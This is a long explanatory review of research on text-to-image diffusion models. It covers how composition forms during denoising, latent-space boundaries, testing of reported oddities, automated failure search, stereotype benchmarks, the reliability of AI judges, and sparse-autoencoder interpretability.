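Two studies from 2026 confirm that broad structure settles before detail in diffusion transformers. In *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap*, Albrychiewicz, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) linked two runs of DiT-XL/2, Peebles and Xie's 28-layer model, by letting the patches of one attend to those of the other. They separated the runs after a chosen number of steps and compared the finished pictures. At every link strength they tried, broad shapes came to match substantially earlier than fine detail.

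In *Same Seed, Different Picture?* (2026), Duan, Feng and colleagues studied four large text-to-image models: FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. At each step, they compared the network's current estimate of the final picture with the finished picture, separately for five levels of detail. In FLUX.1-dev, the four coarser levels were halfway to full agreement when the working image was still more than 90% noise. The finest level reached that point only after the noise fell below 87%. In one example, a woman's pose and hat were in place at 97% noise.

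Duan and colleagues also found that composition depends mainly on the averages of neighbouring noise values. If four neighbouring values are 0.8, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.0, their average is 0.4, and their differences from it are 0.4, −0.8, 0.8 and −0.4. When the researchers kept the averages and redrew all the differences, the features specific to that seed survived in the early estimates, and their similarity to the original run was between 0.86 and 0.98. When they kept the differences and redrew the averages, the similarity was within 0.04 of zero.

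The composition also depends on the number of sampling steps. With 4 steps instead of 50, FLUX.1-dev drew a different person from the same noise, because a single step crossed the whole range in which the composition is decided.

Factors other than composition also matter. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for various numbers of 64 kinds of object, changing one thing at a time. The table shows the average difference in log(1 + count) between the two pictures, using counts from a detection program. A difference of 0.42 is a factor of about 1.5, enough to turn 8 objects into 13 or 5.

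| What changed | Layout kept, large requests (1 = all) | Change in count, requests of 2 to 8 | Change in count, requests of 12 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number requested | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| The seed | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| "Twelve" written as "12", and so on | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| "Photo" replaced by "photograph" | Not given | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Only the fine part of the noise | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

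When a prompt asks for only a few objects, the requested number has by far the largest effect on the count. When it asks for many, an irrelevant change of wording alters the count almost as much as a different number does, and asking for more objects does not reliably produce more. Someone who compared one picture from each of two such prompts could easily invent a reason why the word "photograph" produces more objects. People who counted the objects in a smaller set found a similar pattern. FLUX.2 [klein] and Qwen-Image loosely followed the requested number up to 25, so this weakness varies between models.

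In some models, the seed also affects the picture much less. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, show that SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 [schnell] produce surprisingly similar pictures when given the same prompt repeatedly. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes this as a general problem of models trained to work in a few steps. That training may not be the only cause. In Stable Diffusion 3, *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) found that one component of the activations was nearly the same for 100 different seeds, and argues that it settles too early for the noise to vary the picture's structure much. SDXL Turbo is also one of the two models whose seeds the classifier could identify almost perfectly, and the similarity of its pictures makes it more likely that the classifier relied on faint traces.

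### A lion on one side, a mountain on the other

In the one-number example, the boundary between the two results is a single point. In a real model it could be a surface of any shape. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, mapped small parts of such boundaries using the Fisher metric, which measures how quickly the distribution of pictures changes as one moves through the latent space. For movement along one axis t,

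g(t) = average of [rate of change of log p(x | t)]²

where p(x | t) is the probability of picture x at position t. If the only possible pictures are a lion, with probability p, and a mountain, this becomes

g = (rate of change of p)² / [p(1 − p)]

A boundary is a place where g jumps. Suppose p is 0.5. If p changes by 0.1 per unit of distance, g is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. If it changes by 10 per unit, g is 100/0.25 = 400.

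Lobashev and colleagues used Dreamshaper 8, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 steps. For each slice they drew three random blocks of noise and mixed them:

z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀)

with α and β between 0 and 1, and then rescaled z to the usual length of a noise block. They made three slices of 60,000 pictures each. Their sampler added no fresh noise, so every point gave exactly one picture and there was no spread of probabilities to measure. They estimated one from CLIP instead, treating two points as hard to tell apart if their pictures had similar embeddings.

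The map had smooth regions with abrupt changes between them. At one boundary, the picture switched between a lion and a mountain when the position changed by 0.00001. Further magnification, down to 0.00000001, kept revealing similar patterns of interleaved lions and mountains, so Lobashev and colleagues call the boundary fractal.

They explain the abruptness with two clusters at −1 and +1, each with a spread of σ. At the end of denoising, the distance between two nearby points on either side of the midpoint grows at a rate proportional to

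1 + (1 − σ²)/σ⁴

This is 13 for σ = 0.5 and 9,901 for σ = 0.1, so tighter clusters have a sharper boundary. That boundary is still a single point, so the calculation does not explain a fractal. Rounding may partly explain it. The researchers stopped magnifying at what they give as the limit of 16-bit numbers, but 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 2 are 0.0005 to 0.001 apart. If the program stored the noise in this format, a step of 0.00001 would have left most values unchanged and moved a few to the next value the format can hold.

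The prompt, "High quality picture, 4k, detailed", also matters because it names no subject, so the noise had to determine whether the picture showed an animal or a landscape. With "a lion on a rock", the boundaries might separate only poses. When Lobashev and colleagues let the sampler add a little fresh noise, the sharp boundaries disappeared from the CLIP-based map. The result therefore covers three flat slices through the noise of one U-Net model, with one prompt and a deterministic sampler. It fits the uneven steps that Guo and colleagues measured in Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, neither they nor the 2026 studies of diffusion transformers, which are about timing and the scale of the noise, examined the shape of any boundary.

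### Ten points on every axis

Sixty thousand pictures cover a two-dimensional slice about as densely as a grid with 245 points on each axis. The same density in four dimensions would take 3.6 billion pictures.

Even a coarse grid soon becomes too large to generate as dimensions are added. Ten points per axis means 100 pictures in two dimensions and 10ᵏ in k dimensions. Ten dimensions require 10 billion pictures, as many as people make with OpenAI's tools in two and a half weeks. Twenty dimensions would take about 480 million years at that rate. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1 has 16,384 dimensions, so a full grid would have 10^16,384 points for each prompt. Even if only the averages of 2 × 2 blocks of this noise mattered, as they do for composition in the models Duan and colleagues tested, 4,096 dimensions would remain.

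Such a grid would also miss a great deal. Ten evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 are about 0.11 apart, so a randomly placed strip 0.01 wide contains one of them about 9% of the time. A patch 0.01 wide in both directions of a two-dimensional slice contains a grid point less than 1% of the time. In many dimensions, even wide regions are hard to hit. A region that covers half of every axis fills a quarter of a two-dimensional slice but less than a millionth of a twenty-dimensional block.

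Random seeds are a better tool for finding out how often something happens, because the number of dimensions drops out of the calculation. If a result appears with probability p, then

chance of seeing it at least once in N pictures = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model produces a strange face once in every ten thousand images, trying 30,000 seeds gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in a billion, the same chance requires 3 billion images, more than any research group is likely to make. People make 4 billion images with OpenAI's tools each week, so an oddity that rare would appear among them about four times a week.

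## From shared examples to planned tests, from 2023

So many people make pictures with these models that somebody will always have a strange one to post. If nobody edited the picture or left out part of the prompt, the post proves that the model can produce it. It may also suggest a hypothesis worth testing, as the farmers' subtitles did. But readers can't tell how often the picture appears, because they don't know how many others the poster made. To identify a cause, someone has to change one part of the input and see whether the oddity goes away. They also have to compare the prompt or model with others before they can show that it is unusual.

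### The arithmetic of a viral post

Suppose that a nonword produces the same creature in ten pictures out of ten. If the creature is missing from a share q of all the pictures the word could produce, then

chance of ten out of ten = (1 − q)¹⁰

A word that fails 26% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect run of ten therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about one in four. A perfect run of 30 lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 9.5%, and getting it below 5% takes a run of 59.

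The calculation assumes that the user made only those ten pictures and would have reported any result. But people on social media choose what to post. After filtering, 3 of Fraser's 200 sound-symbolic nonwords, or 1.5%, were fully consistent. At that rate, if 1,000 people each try one such word, about 15 will get a consistent character or object. If mainly those 15 post their results, someone who sees only the posts could easily conclude that nonsense words usually produce consistent images.

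Making only a few pictures per word makes the problem worse. Suppose that no word is fully consistent, but each produces one particular subject in half its pictures. If 1,000 users each test a different word by making four pictures, about one in 16 will get that subject every time, so they would find about 62 words that look perfectly consistent.

People also see faces in clouds and wall sockets, a tendency psychologists call pareidolia, and they can easily do the same with a half-formed picture. Anyone who has heard of Loab can do so even more easily, because they know what sort of woman to look for. Viewers also see faces that aren't there in ordinary pictures, so a test should show them pictures from both the suspect prompt and a harmless one, without labels. If they see a face in 12% of the first group and 11% of the second, the difference is too small to need much explanation.

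### What people find by playing

A planned test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include or a program could generate. People who play with a model try much stranger things. *The Prompt Artists* (Chang, Druga and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 161 users of text-to-image models at a large US technology company and interviewed 11 of the most prolific, each of whom had made thousands of pictures. In the survey, 79% of those who gave their reasons mentioned curiosity. One interviewee typed a random string, got a beautiful picture, and named that prompt as their proudest achievement.

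Another interviewee, Paul Emmerich, looked for glitches on purpose. Emmerich noticed that the model drew reflections imperfectly and tended to turn the backs of cats into cat faces. Emmerich used both glitches to make artworks. One of the prompts, which few test designers would have written, began "a hybrid of a clock and a snail on an infinite mirror".

Some of the artists did a little testing. Five wrote prompt templates with blanks for other people to fill in, and one described rewriting such a prompt until it reliably reproduced a good result. This is close to replication, except that nobody keeps the versions that failed. Dan Smith had learned early on that the model drew paws badly, and he often added "tall grass" to his prompts to hide them. His observation is useful even without a failure rate, which a researcher could get by counting toes in a few hundred generated images of animals.

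The interviewees all worked for one company, and Chang and colleagues were studying artists' habits, not the model's errors. The interviews are good evidence that people try inputs a designer would miss, but they don't show how many of the resulting discoveries would hold up when tested.

### Texts that the encoder confuses

*Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced MultiMon, a program designed to find faults without starting from a list of suspected ones. It looks for two sentences that mean different things but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups". An image generator that relies on CLIP will probably draw the same sort of table for both, so at least one picture will be wrong.

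MultiMon compares every pair of sentences in a large collection using both CLIP and a second encoder trained only on text. From the pairs that the second encoder places well apart, it keeps the 150 that CLIP places closest together. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then describes general patterns in these pairs, such as CLIP ignoring quantifiers, and writes new pairs to fit each description. The search takes little compute because it doesn't generate any pictures.

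GPT-4 used two collections of sentences to produce 14 types of failure, including negation, number and spatial relations. For 12 of the 14, at least half of the newly written pairs were again very close in CLIP. When the researchers asked language models for likely failures without showing them the 150 pairs, the answers covered only 2. Most of the list therefore came from the search rather than from information about CLIP already in the language models.

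Similar embeddings don't guarantee wrong pictures, so Tong and colleagues also checked the pictures. They took 100 pairs of texts from MultiMon and 100 from a version that started with random pairs of captions, and gave each pair to one of four image generators. Two of the researchers, who didn't know which version a pair came from, looked at one picture at a time with both texts and chose the text that matched, or neither. A pair failed if they chose the wrong text or neither for at least one of its pictures. Of MultiMon's pairs, 80% failed, compared with 20% of the others.

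Some of those failures may come from the question rather than the generator. One of the 14 types concerns time, and Tong and colleagues note that a wind turbine "at rest" and one "in motion" might look identical in a still picture. Someone guessing between two such texts will get at least one of the two pictures wrong three times in four. The labellers could flag pairs whose texts described the same pictures, which should have caught some of these cases.

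The failures also occurred in two generators with other text encoders, DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3, on about 70% of the inputs tested in each. However, the 27 inputs came from the figures of an earlier version of the paper, where they had served as striking examples, so a random set would probably have failed less often. MultiMon finds only confusions between two texts, so it would miss a nonword like "Crungus" that produces images of a goblin, unless another sentence happened to have nearly the same embedding.

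### Searching prompts and starting noise

A guided search can reach small regions of the starting noise that random seeds would miss, because it uses each result to choose the next input. Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) built such a search, SAGE, in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*. SAGE prompts a text-to-image model for a photo of one of 20 common things, such as a cat, and uses image classifiers to score whether the thing appears in the picture. It then changes the input to lower the score.

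To adjust the starting noise, SAGE repeatedly calculates which small change would lower the score most and makes that change. The signal used for this calculation fades when traced back through all the denoising steps, so SAGE adds a temporary shortcut from the starting noise to a later step and removes it before making the final picture.

Words can't change by small amounts, so the search for prompts works differently. SAGE first adjusts the embedding of an imaginary extra word until the cat disappears. A language model then lists plausible next words, and SAGE adds the one whose embedding is closest to the adjusted one. It repeats this for up to ten words, which usually gives a readable sentence instead of gibberish.

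Liu and colleagues repeated each experiment 512 times. Three people then checked whether the apparent failures were real. A prompt search counted as successful if the object was missing from more than 10 of 100 pictures.

| Search in Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Success according to classifiers | Success according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise, SAGE | 100% | 80.7% |
| Starting noise, standard method | 64.3% | 12.5% |
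| Prompts, SAGE | 55.3% | 59.8% |
| Prompts, simpler search | 9.6% | 6.4% |

The second row shows how automated scoring can mislead. Most of the pictures the standard method found showed the object clearly, but the classifiers missed it. SAGE reduced this problem by adding a classifier trained to recognise objects from their outlines alone. In a separate comparison of 40 runs, that addition raised the share of real failures from 32.5% to 77.5%.

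"A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but SAGE found that replacing "and" with "fighting" removed the cat from 97% of the pictures. Only that word changed, so it is very likely the cause. SAGE also found connected regions of starting noise that gave distorted pictures whatever the prompt. Most of this noise passed statistical checks for ordinary random noise, so a normal seed could in principle produce it.

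These percentages measure how often a search succeeds, and even a search that always succeeds may be finding very rare failures. To estimate how often users would encounter a failure, Liu and colleagues returned to random noise and plain prompts. For five kinds of object that SAGE had identified as fragile, the object was missing from 2.7% of pictures made by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% of those made by version 1.5, and 50.5% of those made by GLIDE, an older OpenAI model.

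*FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later tested far more prompts, though only simple ones. It combined 758 things with up to two of 437 attributes and made 25 pictures for each prompt. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, chose the best description of each picture from a list. A prompt failed if fewer than 80% of these choices were correct. If an image model couldn't draw a screwdriver, the search skipped red and wooden screwdrivers. It also gave priority to prompts that were likely to fail.

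In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 162 of the 758 things (21%) failed when prompted on their own. The search found 247,430 failing prompts, 56% of those it tried, but it was designed to find failures, so that figure is not a failure rate for ordinary prompts. The judge agreed with people about 96% of the time on things and about 85% on attributes. If it consistently misread an attribute such as "gloomy", every gloomy thing would count as a failure, so some of the 247,430 failures are probably the judge's mistakes.

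### One scene, three prompts

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built control prompts into *IMPLICIT-Bench*, which tests what models add when a prompt leaves something out and whether a user can override the addition. Each of its 1,831 items describes one scene in three ways, for a total of 5,493 prompts. In one item, the neutral prompt is "a mover helping with relocation", one variant asks for a man, and the other asks for a woman. Alibaba's Qwen-Image drew a man for the neutral prompt, and still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt asked for a woman.

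The scenes came from two published collections of stereotypes, which a language model rewrote as prompts. Qwen-Image made three pictures for each prompt, and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, judged whether each showed the stereotype, its opposite or neither. For neutral prompts, it judged that 52.5% of pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4% the opposite. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, put these figures at 37.0% and 3.5%, mostly because it answered "neither" more often. The judges gave directly opposite answers for only 0.8% of all the pictures, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

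The next table groups the scenes by how strongly the model leaned toward the stereotype without being asked, according to Qwen3-VL.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Requests for the stereotype that worked | Requests for the opposite that worked | Requests for the opposite that gave the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| 1 or 2 of 3 | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
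| 3 of 3 | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Neutral prompts alone would have missed the results in the last column, and if the test had used only explicit requests, researchers could have blamed the failures on attributes that are hard to draw. In the first row, the model was about equally bad at both requests, which suggests that difficulty drawing the attributes was the main problem there.

Planned tests can also suffer from the selection that affects viral posts. Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept those in which at least one of two AI judges found that Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype, so the 52.5% describes scenes chosen because they showed the effect. Some of them were also kept by chance. According to Qwen3-VL, 86.6% of a sample of 299 kept scenes leaned toward the stereotype with the original seeds, but only 61.2% did with three new ones. The difference between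 the two kinds of request remained with the new seeds, at 45.7 percentage points for scenes with the strongest lean.

The researchers ran only the neutral prompts on all four generators. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is extremely stereotypical, the averages were 3.16 for Google's Nano Banana 2, 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3, 3.39 for Qwen-Image and 3.49 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The averages were similar even though the researchers had chosen the scenes using Qwen-Image alone. Nano Banana 2's average excludes the 21.2% of requests for which it returned no picture.

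### When the judge is wrong

Twelve volunteers from Dai and colleagues' research group rated pictures from 100 of the scenes without knowing which prompt had produced them. Their ratings correlated well with those of the two AI judges used for selection (0.76 and 0.78), but some pictures got very different scores from the volunteers and the judges. One showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. The volunteers gave it an average of 0.42 for gender stereotyping, but both judges gave it 4, apparently because of the trophies.

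Agreement between AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and AI judges compared pairs of pictures for how strongly they expressed a value. The AI judges agreed with one another 74% of the time, while people agreed with one another only 54% of the time. But a majority of people called the two pictures about equal for 30 of the 60 pairs, and a majority of AI judges did so for only 5. A researcher who checked one AI judge against another would have missed this shared tendency.

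Accuracy also depends on the question. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), AI judges agreed with people on about 85% of 5,924 yes-or-no decisions. The people saw the pictures in random order and did not know which generator had made each one. The scoring procedure in *GenOlympiad* (2026) agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On 117 questions that depended on particular evidence in the picture, agreement was only 68.4% when the researchers did not have the judge ground its answer in that evidence first.

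*ImagenWorld* (2026) found that an AI judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another on whether a picture fitted its prompt, but that it was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text. This is a serious weakness for studying odd pictures, since the oddity may be such a defect.

Older automated judges can be too strict. In *EPIC* (2026), the standard program for the GenEval test marked 227 pictures as failures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them satisfied their prompts. GPT-5.5 did not check the pictures that had passed, so the audit could not find any that the program had wrongly accepted.

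The risk is greatest when the model that selects the pictures is similar to the one that scores them. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes an AI model that picked the best of 16 pictures for each prompt. An AI judge then passed many of the picks that people considered wrong, and a second judge from a different family of models made the same kind of mistake, though less often. Selecting the pictures a model scores highest also selects those it overrates by mistake, and other models may share its weaknesses.

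Human scoring also needs a protocol. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed earlier studies and found problems with the reliability and transparency of their human evaluations, but its experiments showed that the automated measures of the time did not match human perception.

### Testing a newly reported oddity

Suppose that a user reports that the made-up word "dravelin" always produces an owl. The following test needs only a few thousand pictures.

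1. Fix the wording. Copy the exact prompt, settings and model version, and decide what counts as an owl before making any pictures. Leave room to record other things that keep appearing. Kasaei and Rohban point out that most evaluations check only whether the requested things are present and overlook what the model adds.

2. Use at least 100 new seeds, and leave the user's own pictures out of the count. If all 100 show an owl, the true failure rate is probably below 3%. On a closed service that doesn't let users set the seed, send the prompt in 100 separate conversations.

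3. Make matched controls with the same seeds. Changing one letter tests whether the exact spelling matters, and 20 other nonwords of similar length test whether the model often draws owls when it has little to go on. An empty prompt is also worth including. If "dravelin" gives 90 owls in 100 and the other nonwords average 60, most of the effect has nothing to do with the word.

4. Repeat the test on several models, with at least two different text encoders among them. If the owl appears only in models that use CLIP, the encoder is the first place to look for a cause.

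5. Shuffle all the pictures, remove the prompts, and have at least two people score them independently, with "can't tell" as an option. An AI judge can take over the bulk of the work if it matches people on a random sample that includes both owls and controls.

6. Publish a log of every prompt, seed, setting and picture, including the abandoned attempts. One owl word is a striking result if "dravelin" was the first word the user tried, and an unremarkable one if it was the two-hundredth.

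## Sparse autoencoders as a catalogue of features, from 2024

A planned test can show that "dravelin" produces owls, but not how the denoiser builds them. Studying single units doesn't explain this well, because one unit often responds to several concepts. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers don't have to name the features in advance, so a dictionary could include a feature for something nobody knew the model could draw.

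### Building a dictionary

Researchers first run the image model on many prompts and save the activations of one layer. Every position in the working image has its own activation, often a list of 1,280 numbers. Call this list x (in earlier formulas x was the noisy picture). The autoencoder calculates

h = S(Wx + b) and x′ = Vh + c

where W, b, V and c are learned. The list h holds the strength of every feature and is often four times as long as x. S keeps only the largest entries, perhaps 10 or 20 out of 5,120, and sets the others to zero. Each column of V is the direction of one feature, so x′ is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus the constant c. Training adjusts the learned numbers to make x′ as close to x as possible.

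As a toy example, take a layer with two units in which fur has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and snow has the direction (0.8, −0.6). A furry patch has the activation (1.6, 1.2) and a snowy patch has (1.6, −1.2). The first unit is 1.6 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish fur from snow. Now let the two directions be the columns of V and the rows of W, set b and c to zero, and let S keep only the larger entry. For the furry patch,

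Wx = (0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2, 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.6 × 1.2) = (2.00, 0.56)

so h = (2, 0) and x′ = 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), a perfect reconstruction. The snowy patch gives h = (0, 2). Fur and snow still share the first unit, but each now has its own entry in h.

This works only if few features are present at once. A patch of snow-covered fur, where fur and snow each have a strength of 1, has the activation (1.6, 0). Both entries of Wx are then 1.28, and keeping just one loses either the fur or the snow.

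To label a feature, a person or a vision-language model looks at the pictures that activate it most strongly and describes what they have in common. To test the label, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to x, as Kwon and colleagues did with their smile direction, and check whether the picture changes as expected. They usually add it to x rather than x′, because x′ is never an exact copy of x and its errors would also affect the picture.

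### Glasses, yarn and tiger stripes

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the one-step model SDXL Turbo. They chose four of the 11 blocks through which the prompt enters the U-Net and saved what each added to the working image for 1.5 million captions. For each block, this gave 384 million activations, from which they learned 5,120 features.

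OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the feature labels for one block. For each feature, it received five unrelated pictures, nine that activated the feature with increasing strength, and the five that activated it most. The labels included "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles".

The features in this block were more specific than its units. Surkov and colleagues sampled ten pictures from the top 5% for each feature and used CLIP to measure how similar they were to each other. The average similarity was 0.76 for features, 0.65 for single units, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures made from the same prompt.

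The features were less reliable at detecting what their labels described. When the researchers generated pictures from the 100 captions closest in meaning to a label, the feature was active somewhere in the picture 60% of the time, compared with 6% for unrelated captions. An inactive "glasses" feature is therefore weak evidence that a picture has no glasses. Switching on a single feature with an empty prompt produced pictures that matched its label with a CLIP score of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for pictures generated from the label itself.

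The blocks also seemed to have different roles. Features in one block changed the composition, those in another changed local details, and those in a third changed colour and texture. The effects of the fourth block, the U-Net's bottleneck, were subtle and hard to describe.

The same features worked in the full SDXL model, which takes many steps and uses guidance, but guidance changed how the researchers had to apply them. When they added a "tiger texture" feature to both the prompted and the unprompted prediction, no stripes appeared, because equal shifts of d cancel in the difference that guidance amplifies and the result moves only by d. With a guidance weight of 7.5, shifting only the prompted prediction moves the result by 7.5d. Adding the feature to the prompted prediction and subtracting it from the unprompted one, which worked best, moves it by 14d.

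### When the composition becomes fixed

A one-step model cannot show how features develop during denoising. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 over 50 steps. They trained separate dictionaries of 5,120 features for the first, middle and last steps, in three blocks at and around the bottleneck. To label the features, they ran detection programs on the finished pictures and named a feature after an object if the feature's active area overlapped the object by more than half.

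They then used the labelled features to predict where each object in the prompt would end up. At the first step, the predictions from the bottleneck had an overlap score of about 0.26. That is not much by itself, because marking the whole picture scored about 0.2 in Tang and colleagues' test of attention maps, which used different pictures.

The interventions give better evidence. Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine each of ten kinds of object, such as a dog or a book, to one quarter of the picture by strengthening the object's features there and reducing them everywhere else. In a separate test, they added a feature for a cartoon look, a painting or a beach scene to the whole picture and counted any rise in the picture's CLIP match with that concept as a success.

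| Stage of denoising | Object in the chosen quarter (chance is 25%) | Successful style edits | Change to the picture from style edits (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The composition can therefore be changed early and is mostly fixed by the middle stage, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' probes and the later work on seeds. However, the early attempts to move objects used a strength of 4,000 and the middle ones only 400. More strength might have moved a few more objects in the middle stage, but those edits already distorted the picture without rearranging it. The style scores are lenient, because 69% of early style edits counted as successes even though these edits mostly rearranged the picture and did not give it the intended style.

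The study also found features that may reflect the autoencoder more than Stable Diffusion. Some were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that because the autoencoder must use a fixed number of features at every position, it falls back on these when it runs out of meaningful ones. The dictionaries were also incomplete. With 20 active features, the dictionaries at the bottleneck explained 57% to 63% of the variation in the activations for prompted predictions, so a rare creature could depend on the variation they leave out.

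### One feature across many steps

With a separate dictionary for each step, feature 1,722 at the middle step has no fixed counterpart at the last. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead trained one dictionary on the whole process. They took the activations of one layer at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a 50-step run. Joining the six lists would have used up most of the features on things that simply carry over, since a linear formula can predict about 67% of the variation at each later point from the point before. They therefore replaced every activation after the first with

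residual = activation − prediction from the previous activation

If the formula predicts 0.7 for a number and the actual value is 0.9, the dictionary receives the difference, 0.2. A feature can then represent something that enters the picture at one moment without having to represent its presence at every later point. The dictionary had 3,840 features, of which about 50 were active at each position. By the researchers' measure, 64% of the features concentrated at least three-fifths of their action between two neighbouring points, compared with 4% in a dictionary trained on the joined lists without this treatment.

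To test whether the features show when something happens, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known points. They compared the features with those from a run without the switch. The timing of the five features that changed most gave the right point in 60% of 1,160 cases, while the dictionary without residuals did no better than chance, at 25%. However, the dictionary with residuals reconstructed the original activations less accurately, explaining 47% of the variation instead of 58%.

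Someone could use this method to find when an unexpected face entered a picture, but they would need a matching run without the face. The five features did not identify the kind of edit, and Yeung and colleagues leave open whether the features cause the changes they mark.

### Diffusion transformers

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the method to FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. Their main dictionary, for layer 18, had 64,000 features. In early attempts, more than 99% of the features were dead (almost never active) because a few dozen directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

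Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a label for each feature and then judged which other pictures fitted the label. The labels were generally more accurate for features than for single units. Shabalin and colleagues also tried a dictionary made of activations copied from the training data, and its labels were about as accurate. On inspection, though, its entries mostly stood for colours, textures and regions, while the learned features more often stood for objects such as hats and faces. The accuracy score does not capture this difference, which matters to someone looking for a feature that stands for a creature.

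Steering worked only when the prompt was already close to the feature. An anime feature changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". A feature's label may therefore be right even if adding the feature to an unrelated prompt does nothing.

Xu and colleagues developed D-Scope, a method that adds a single feature to part of a picture. They compared 150 dictionaries trained on five layers of two one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One dictionary explained 99.97% of the variation in its layer while using only 1.5% of its own features, so a dictionary can reconstruct a layer almost perfectly with most of its features unused.

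D-Scope represents each feature with picture patches rather than a written label. It takes the 64 patches that activate the feature most, from different pictures, and averages their embeddings in SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. To find a feature for "red dress", it subtracts the text embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and looks for the patches that best match the result. This makes it less likely to pick a feature for dresses in general. Some dictionaries had more than 12,000 features with enough patches to search.

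Xu and colleagues then tried 1,000 small edits, such as making a table wooden. They compared the single features with a rewritten prompt and with the full difference in activations between the original picture and the desired one. The results below are for SANA-Sprint.

| Method | Gain in match with the requested change | Change outside the target area (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 0.0379 | 0.393 |
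| Full activation difference | 0.0388 | 0.147 |
| One feature, best dictionary | 0.0334 | 0.166 |

One feature thus achieved 86% of the gain from the full difference, which requires generating the desired picture first. The test favours the single features because SigLIP 2 both selected the feature and scored the result, and because the researchers used the strength that gave the highest score in each case, although they did the same for the full difference.

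### Do the features belong to the model?

If a dictionary listed the features a network really uses, training a second dictionary on that network should give much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on language models. They trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired each feature of one dictionary with a feature of the other to maximise the total similarity. Two features counted as the same if their directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both W and V, where 1 means identical.

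For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 had a counterpart in a dictionary from another run. In a smaller model, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no counterpart in any of eight others. Some of the unmatched features had accurate labels, so each dictionary lacked interpretable features that another contained. An older autoencoder design was more stable across runs than the design that keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, but most of the image studies described above used the latter or a close variant.

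These percentages may not hold for image generators, since language models have different activations and the dictionaries were far larger than Surkov's or Tinaz's. The underlying problem is more general, because Locatello's theorem means that any search for features without labels needs an extra assumption. Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active at once, and in Paulo and Belrose's runs this assumption did not lead to a single set of features.

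The labels may also not show what the generator has learned. Heap and colleagues reported that language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing, also yield features that look interpretable. A random network still gives similar inputs similar activations, so red patches, for example, would tend to be grouped together. Shabalin and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect simple properties such as colour. A good control, like the one Chen and colleagues used for their probes, would be to train a second dictionary on a copy of the generator with random parameters and label its features in the same way.

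A team at Google DeepMind reported negative results with sparse autoencoders in 2025, also on language models. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) cite that work in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* to support the criticism that features are often entangled, noisy or misaligned with human concepts.

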